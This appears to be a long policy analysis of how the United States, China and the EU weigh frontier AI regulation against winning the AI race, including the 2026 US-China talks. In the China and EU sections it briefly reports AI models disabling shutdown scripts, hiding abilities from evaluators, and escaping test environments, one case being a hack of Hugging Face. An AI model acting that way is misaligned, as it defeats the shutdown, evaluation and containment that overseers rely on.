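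Faster American progress helps the United States stay ahead only if it does not help China as much. The June order treats theft of American technology by adversaries as a problem. If China can steal or copy American models, faster American progress also gives China dangerous models sooner. In that case, better security at the companies would do more to preserve the American lead than lighter regulation.

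Finally, somebody has to be willing to use the lead over China to slow down. None of Trump's orders of January 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 defines a sufficient lead or sets a condition for slowing down. The goal in the two 2025 orders is to "sustain and enhance" dominance, which has no end point. Sacks told companies they may slow down whenever they like: "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." No law forbids it, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American competitors as well as to China, which is why Amodei had asked for coordination.

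The Trump administration did more to regulate frontier AI than Trump's speeches suggested. While he was promising to protect the US lead, it required a licence for the best models from the country's most advanced developer, restricted the release of another company's models, took over decisions about early access and demanded incident reports. A government that cared only about winning would not have done these things. Some of the pressure to regulate came from Trump's own side. Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had asked him in May to make testing mandatory.

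Most of these controls keep powerful models away from foreigners and criminals or protect the government's own systems. They are easier for a competing government to accept because they reduce the country's lead only slightly, even when a company loses sales. Lutnick's letter arrived four days after Sacks estimated that lead at six to nine months. The administration has not yet faced the harder choice of whether to delay an American model that is dangerous to Americans when a Chinese model is about to equal it and no other remedy exists.

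## China: state control of AI and the drive to catch up

Like the American government, the Chinese government wants to regulate frontier AI and win the race, but it is in second place. It regulated earlier than the United States, with binding rules for public chatbots in 2023, and no opposition party or independent court can stop it from adding more. Yet its strict controls mostly cover the content models produce for the public, rather than dangerous models. This suggests that legal power over developers is not enough to make a government put safety first.

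### Two goals in one sentence

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 with *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The council told ministries and provinces to speed up the use of AI across the economy, increase the supply of data, computing power and talent, and develop open-source AI. The targets include more than 70 per cent adoption of smart terminals by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025). Cities also provide their own funding, and in 2026 the city of Beijing was offering developers vouchers for computing power, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and security.

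China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for both catching up in AI and keeping it under control. At a Politburo session in April 2025 he warned of unprecedented risks and told officials to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, so that Chinese AI would run on technology that China controls. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported. He said much the same in Washington in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

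In September 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out both goals in one sentence of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The sentence gives development and safety equal weight, makes promoting innovation the first priority, and makes preventing risk both the starting point and the aim. An official deciding whether to hold back a model could cite it to support either choice. TC260 also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software, and on that view making Chinese chips is a safety measure.

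### What a developer must do before release

A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and be registered. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which checks them and passes them to the national office.

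TC260 set out the test in a 2024 standard. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breach of privacy. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions on Chinese politics and history, so the company can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

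Labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Developers must put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that promises support for research and computing infrastructure, along with better monitoring of risks. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, judged in *AI Safety in China #23* that the article is mainly a policy signal and puts no new binding duties on developers.

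These rules are mainly about content, so a model can pass the CAC's test and still be very good at breaking into a power grid. In the 2024 standard, TC260 asked developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so a developer can run a dangerous model internally without registering it. Unlike American officials, however, the CAC has the legal power to keep an unregistered chatbot off the market. It could add a test for hacking or weapons knowledge to a procedure that companies already follow.

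In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies went a little further with guidelines on AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reported that the agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines are closer to a safety constraint, though a duty to improve is hard to enforce without a stated minimum standard.

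### Catastrophe in the voluntary documents

Chinese officials have dealt with catastrophic risk mostly in non-binding frameworks that TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. In the first, from 2024, TC260 did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In September 2025, Framework 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also introduced risk grading, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but found the countermeasures weak.

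Framework 3.0 is more concrete. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. It also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement. But TC260 proposes only to study what rules everyone might agree on for catastrophic risk.

Companies can legally ignore the frameworks, but they may hesitate to do so because the regulator behind them also decides whether their chatbots can open to the public. Until recently there was little sign of such caution. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke also describes a change in the weeks before December. Tencent published an 81-page report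 on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether a model could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest release.

### Three changes of course

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, when Chinese developers were in some distress. The United States had cut them off from the best chips in October 2022, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month after. DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* recalls Chinese commentators asking why the breakthrough had not happened in China. The final rules, in July, were much softer:

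- The draft made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version asks for effective measures to improve it.
- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version sets no deadline.
- The draft had its own scale of fines, which the final version leaves to existing laws.
- The final version exempts developers that do not offer their models to the public in China.

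Some of the changes to the draft were practical fixes, because nobody could guarantee that everything in a training set scraped from the internet was true. But competitiveness very likely played a part. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the final version, including the state planning agency and the ministries for science and industry. They added articles encouraging innovation in algorithms and chips, and kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values". The government treated political content as a true safety constraint and most of the other burdens on developers as negotiable.

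It is harder to tell why the State Council dropped the national AI law from its legislative plans. The 2023 and 2024 plans listed a draft, but the 2025 plan replaced it with vaguer wording about AI's healthy development. The government may have wanted to avoid burdening national champions, since 2025 was the year of DeepSeek's first worldwide success and of American deregulation. The ministries may also have failed to agree, or preferred to keep regulating one application at a time. No official cited the AI race as the reason.

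The AI law returned to the government's agenda in 2026. At a July briefing, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, praised the huge new models from DeepSeek and Moonshot and promised faster work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). An NDRC official repeated the promise in November. China still had no national law devoted to AI then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Like the US Commerce Department under the three bills in Congress, the NDRC would promote the AI industry while helping to write its safety rules.

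China tightened its control most clearly on October 16, 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Officials had been meeting privately since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) and *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) describe a published draft that treats the various ways of sending AI abroad very differently.

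| What leaves China, and how | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Banned |
| Core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents built for defence or critical infrastructure | Banned |
| A restricted model (for example, one with 2 trillion parameters or more) installed on computers abroad | Licence needed; automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own cloud |
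| AI technology that a developer makes open source in future | Automatic licence |
| Remote access to a restricted model, through an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Technology already open-sourced or published in papers | Outside the controls |

The comment period ran until November 15, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement (China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026).

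The ministry's first stated reason was safety, including keeping AI under human control. This is convincing for the ban on malware technology, since criminals could use it against anyone, including China. The rest looks more like protection of a commercial and strategic asset. The same draft covers solar panel manufacturing, which has no obvious connection to human control of AI. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for trade secrets but not for dangerous tools, which remain dangerous after better ones appear.

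The automatic licence for open-sourcing is even harder to justify on safety grounds. A developer that provides remote access can monitor users and cut them off, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. TC260 notes that users may also remove such a model's safeguards. Yet a company would need an ordinary licence to install a large model for one foreign customer and only an automatic one to release it to everyone. The ministry said it wanted to support open-source innovation. The best defence of the arrangement is that officials learn which models are about to be exported even when licences are automatic, and they could start refusing them later.

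### Racing from behind

American companies have a narrow lead in models and dominate advanced chips, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, which cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Chan reports that US-led export controls still keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, so Chinese developers have to use weaker chips.

How Chinese models stay so close on weaker chips is disputed. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Beijing called the accusations groundless. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building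 competing models.

The answer matters for safety as well as trade. If the committee is right, Chinese developers depend on new American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too, at least once they had copied the models already on the market. That would greatly weaken Trump's claim that restraint would only benefit China. His claim is stronger if Chinese developers could have got this far alone.

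Some safety measures are harder to accept for a country that is behind. The White House can think of a 30-day review as giving up part of its lead, but China has no lead to give up. An equal pause on both sides would also keep China in second place, which helps to explain its reaction to the American calls in September for a slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called them "fearmongering" and state media called them a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

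The shortage of chips also pushes developers to release their models' weights openly, the least reversible kind of release. A company that doesn't have enough chips to serve millions of users while training its next model can let other people run its models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* makes this point and adds that open models win goodwill abroad and undercut expensive American ones. The hazard is also growing. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British government test environment that was supposed to contain it.

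But being behind also gives a government early warning. Chinese officials could study what Anthropic's Mythos did to software security and prepare before a Chinese company had anything as strong. The export control talks began in June, soon after Mythos had alarmed governments. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts expected a regulatory shift as Chinese models closed the gap, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicted that the most powerful ones would not stay freely downloadable. Alibaba already keeps its strongest model closed. It is hard to tell the two goals apart here, because a model that has nearly caught up is both more dangerous to give away and more valuable to keep.

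### Policy, diplomacy or both

Specialists disagree about how seriously to take Beijing's safety language. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing for the university's security studies centre, CISS, sees a real consensus on safety emerging among Chinese developers. Thorbecke also believes it is real, but argues that this is because a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its grip on power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, however, rates China's willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety as low, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

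Others think Beijing hasn't decided. That view came up in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 conversation with Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests a bureaucratic explanation, that the yearly frameworks help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

The diplomatic use is clear. TC260 publishes Framework 3.0 in Chinese and English in one document, which promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July. The commerce ministry has promised to ease technology exports to the organization's members. Talk of human control also makes Xi look responsible beside Trump, and it required little of him at the September summit, where neither side agreed to slow down. But diplomacy alone wouldn't explain the agent guidelines,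 which apply to Chinese developers, or export registration, which burdens Chinese companies.

China may lack rules on loss of control because its government sincerely believes the risk is not urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that the risk exists but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. A government that shares this view expects AI to develop differently than Amodei does, and would regulate lightly even without a rival.

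That excuse doesn't apply to hacking. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, and the commerce ministry considers AI-driven malware dangerous enough to ban its export. Yet none of the binding rules described here requires Chinese developers to test a model's hacking ability before releasing it in China.

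## The European Union: a level above states that also wants to compete

The 27 members of the European Union, unlike the United States and China, have a higher authority that can at least partly settle the conflict between regulating frontier AI and trying to win the race. EU law overrides national law, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce some of it directly against companies. If an authority above states were enough to put safety ahead of the race, one would expect to see that in Europe.

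### What frontier developers must do

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Most of these companies must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that cost tens of millions of dollars when the Act passed.

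*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission counts chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking among the systemic risks. Neither the American benchmark nor the Chinese chatbot test covers all of these. But developers in Europe largely assess themselves, and no official has to approve a model before its release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter and that Meta did not sign.

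The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order changes and take a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026, just before these powers began, two OpenAI models left their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Developers already had to report serious incidents, though it was debatable whether this one met the definition. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for not reporting it.

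The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

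The EU AI Office is small for its job. It has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wants to add 38 people for enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### How competitiveness entered

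In September 2024, a month after the AI Act became law, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report the Commission had asked him to write. He recommended more public computing power for AI companies and exemptions for small firms from rules that only large ones can meet. In a passage that the entrepreneur Patrick Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and over 270 regulators. His example of excessive caution was the Act's extra duties for models above the computing threshold. This example fits poorly with his argument about small firms, because few of them could afford a training run of that size.

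The Commission accepted much of his diagnosis and in January 2025 published a strategy called the Competitiveness Compass. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025) describes great-power rivalry and a competition for technological supremacy, and treats Europe's competitiveness as inseparable from what Europe stands for.

Draghi returned to Brussels that September and noted in a speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, China 15 and the EU three. He now wanted to pause the next stage of rules, which covered "high-risk" uses of AI. These include hiring, credit scoring, exams and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety part in products such as medical devices. He had little complaint about the duties on general-purpose models, since the code of practice had clarified who was responsible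 for what.

By then the Commission was under pressure from businesses, member states and the United States. Businesses had repeatedly called on it to "stop the clock", as Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties for those models began on time. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause, and in November France and Germany jointly asked to delay the high-risk rules by a year. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris in February that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

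### What the omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described it as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from Big Tech and boost competitiveness. The Commission replied, "Simplification is not deregulation."

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions, on June 16, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

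| Duty | Under the original Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028; machinery moves to its own safety law |
| Hidden marks on AI-generated content | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale |
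| Staff training in AI | Ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Take measures to support it |
| Sexual images of real people without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems made for this or lacking safeguards against it, from December 2, 2026 |
| Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for frontier models | From August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

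The EU therefore did not delay or cut the duties on frontier models. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the omnibus changed only one provision, removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. That power might have been useful against a company that refuses to sign a code, such as Meta, but Meta still has to meet the underlying duties.

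The AI Office also gained powers over products such as chatbots that a developer builds on its own model. It can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. A developer can face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it resists an inspection.

The EU gave mostly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for supervising the market, though the deadline was August 2025. With no standards and few regulators, the rules would have cost conscientious companies a lot of money without catching many careless ones. But the member states had caused part of the problem themselves, and some of them had wanted a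 delay anyway.

More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions attacked the wider package, which also loosened privacy rules, as a historic rollback of digital rights. An exemption for existing systems strengthens their case. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin unless its design changes significantly, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring hiring and credit systems to market under this exemption, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The EU maintains that the omnibus does not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption.

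The delay to the high-risk rules seems to reflect both conflicting goals and a lack of working regulators. The EU acknowledged the dangers in its own law, then postponed the rules meant to address them, partly to help European companies compete. But it might have needed some delay even without foreign rivals.

### Why the frontier duties survived

Draghi had criticised the frontier duties, and dozens of companies had asked the Commission to postpone them. An optimist about authority above the state can point out that the EU still kept them intact and began enforcing them on schedule.

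A less flattering explanation is that Europe, with three of the 58 large models that Draghi counted, had few frontier developers to protect. Most of the cost of the frontier duties falls on American companies, while the high-risk duties also burden European manufacturers, banks and hospitals. A government that cared only about its own firms would have relaxed the high-risk rules and left the frontier rules alone, as the EU did. American export controls were easy to accept for a similar reason.

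The practical explanation also fits, because frontier developers had a finished code of practice but the high-risk standards were still missing. So the omnibus isn't evidence of which goal the EU would put first if the two conflicted over frontier models.

An earlier episode is better evidence. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three countries are the EU's largest economies, but they lost the main argument, and the final Act included binding duties. The heaviest duties applied only above a computing threshold that few models had then reached, and the code of practice gave companies a large part in working out the details. Still, the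 EU overruled its members' competitiveness goals at a time when a European company seemed to have a chance of catching up.

Enforcing the rules against American companies is now the harder test. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price." Draghi had already said that Europe's reliance on American defence was one reason it had accepted a trade deal largely on American terms. If the AI Office never fines a frontier developer that breaks the rules, the reason may be weakness toward Washington more than a wish to win the race.

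By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

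### What the higher level adds

The EU has removed one kind of race between its member states. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so France can't keep Mistral at home by offering it lighter rules than Germany would. EU law is also fairly hard to undo. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office, whereas the omnibus needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and the support of most national governments, and took eight months in public view. Legislators added the ban on sexual deepfakes during that process.

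But the members never gave the EU authority over everything. The AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where states are least willing to accept limits that their rivals may ignore. The European Commission also has the same two goals as the member governments. Its *AI Act* page presents the law as a way to address the risks of AI and to give Europe a leading role globally. The AI Office has something close to a dual mandate, since it both polices developers and works on AI innovation.

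The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, faces the same conflict as a single state. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration, and in June they put it off for at least another year in favour of a broader one. Also in February, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. The missing bill matters more than the new name, because the institute still works on weapons, cyberattacks and other severe risks. Its testers are among the best in any government, but they rely on developers' cooperation to test models, while the EU's AI Office can demand access. Britain also had no frontier AI law that would let them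 stop a release.

EU membership doesn't fully explain the difference. Britain hopes to attract the leading American developers, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services the same day it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The EU is a larger market, so a developer would lose more by staying out of it.

The EU's leaders seem to recognise the limits of their authority. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels has warned that fierce competition is leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. It renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. None of these bodies can impose rules on the United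 States or China as the EU can on its members, so a pact would need both countries' consent.

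## The 2026 talks between the United States and China

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in person three times in 2026. Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi went to Washington in September, and they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the Americans, they also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. They did not announce any agreement to delay or limit a model.

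### Beijing: "standard guardrails"

On the flight home from Beijing on May 15, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When a reporter asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two men also discussed the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under an American licence.

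Four months later, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the governments had signed nothing on guardrails and no chips had shipped. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, crediting the visit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. Trump's next move supports Stan's view. To protect the American lead, he called off his own order on voluntary model reviews six days after that flight.

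### Washington: a dialogue and a hotline

The September meeting produced more, largely because Bessent had prepared it. In talks with Chinese officials beforehand, he focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security.

On the morning of the summit, September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI where it was and added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi spoke that day of a responsibility to manage AI for good, which The Business Times presented as a contrast with Trump. Trump was partly right about China's position, since Xi had not asked for a slowdown either.

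The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both and said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

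Neither result came with much detail. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also limited the dialogue from the start. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

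The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Trump dislikes because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake. This commitment is the easiest to check. In November, China's state news agency was still quoting Xi on "artificial intelligence" and using "super intelligence" only for Trump's remarks. The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one government has described.

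### Shenzhen: signals in both directions

On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

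Six days later, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The existing controls let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centre operators also need a licence to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The department said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026).

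The date of the chip rule may have had little to do with the summit. An alleged espionage scandal around Nvidia had strengthened the members of Congress who wanted stricter controls, and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes the rule as coming amid that backlash. Two departments were also pursuing different policies. Bessent's Treasury had led the preparations for the dialogue, and Lutnick's Commerce Department wrote the chip rule. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played this down. Only Trump had authority over both men, and he let both policies go ahead.

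Trump sent opposing signals on the day he met Xi. That morning, he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle SI" and would not let it happen. Hours later, after the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

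Whether Trump contradicted himself depends partly on one word in the speech. Bloomberg and the White House press pool quoted him as opposing any "robust" regulation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) and Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) have "globalist" instead. If he said "robust", he was ruling out all strong rules, including American ones. If he said "globalist", he was repeating Kratsios's objection to international control, and two governments could still agree on a few limits and each enforce them at home. Both versions rule out an international regulator with power over American companies.

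The Chinese account of the meeting was more general. Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more against AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a state news agency report that Xiong (2026) edited for another Chinese outlet. The report listed super intelligence among the areas where Trump wanted more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. It did not mention minimum guardrails or an exchange on testing.

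Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account doesn't mention this agreement either. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it, and Bessent may have been giving that general remark a narrower, military reading. The leaders may also have agreed on exactly what he described, with Beijing choosing not to publicise it.

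### Commands, feedback and talk

The table sorts the outcomes of the three meetings into commands (which somebody has to obey), feedback, and mere talk. It also includes the chip rule for comparison.

| Item | Type | Who has confirmed it | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Feedback, once someone uses it | Both governments | Only if it hears of an incident some other way |
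| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Talk that could improve each side's process model | Both governments | It can see who turns up and what they share |
| Exchange on testing before release | Planned feedback, on methods | Bessent | Partly, by testing released models itself |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | A safety constraint that each state would have to impose on itself | Bessent | Hardly at all |
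| "Minimum guardrails" | Talk | Trump | No, because nobody has defined them |
| US chip rule of November 16 | Command | The Commerce Department, acting alone | Yes, because the licensing rules are public |

The only command in the table did not come from the talks. Anything Trump and Xi agree on becomes a command only when each government makes it a domestic law or order, and Bessent described no such order when he announced the military agreement.

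The chip rule also limits AI development, since training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. So the administration rejects strong regulation of AI but is willing to limit its development in China. A supporter could defend this on safety grounds, because fewer chips may mean fewer dangerous Chinese models. Bessent made a similar argument about the American lead, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. But limiting only China's development does nothing about dangerous American models. It also gives Beijing a reason to suspect that any joint limit the Americans propose is another way to hold China back.

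The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, and it would be worth having even if neither country slowed its AI development. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank, much as two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. Chinese officials could easily take it for an attack by the American state. A quick warning, with enough technical detail to help them shut the agent out, might prevent retaliation. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

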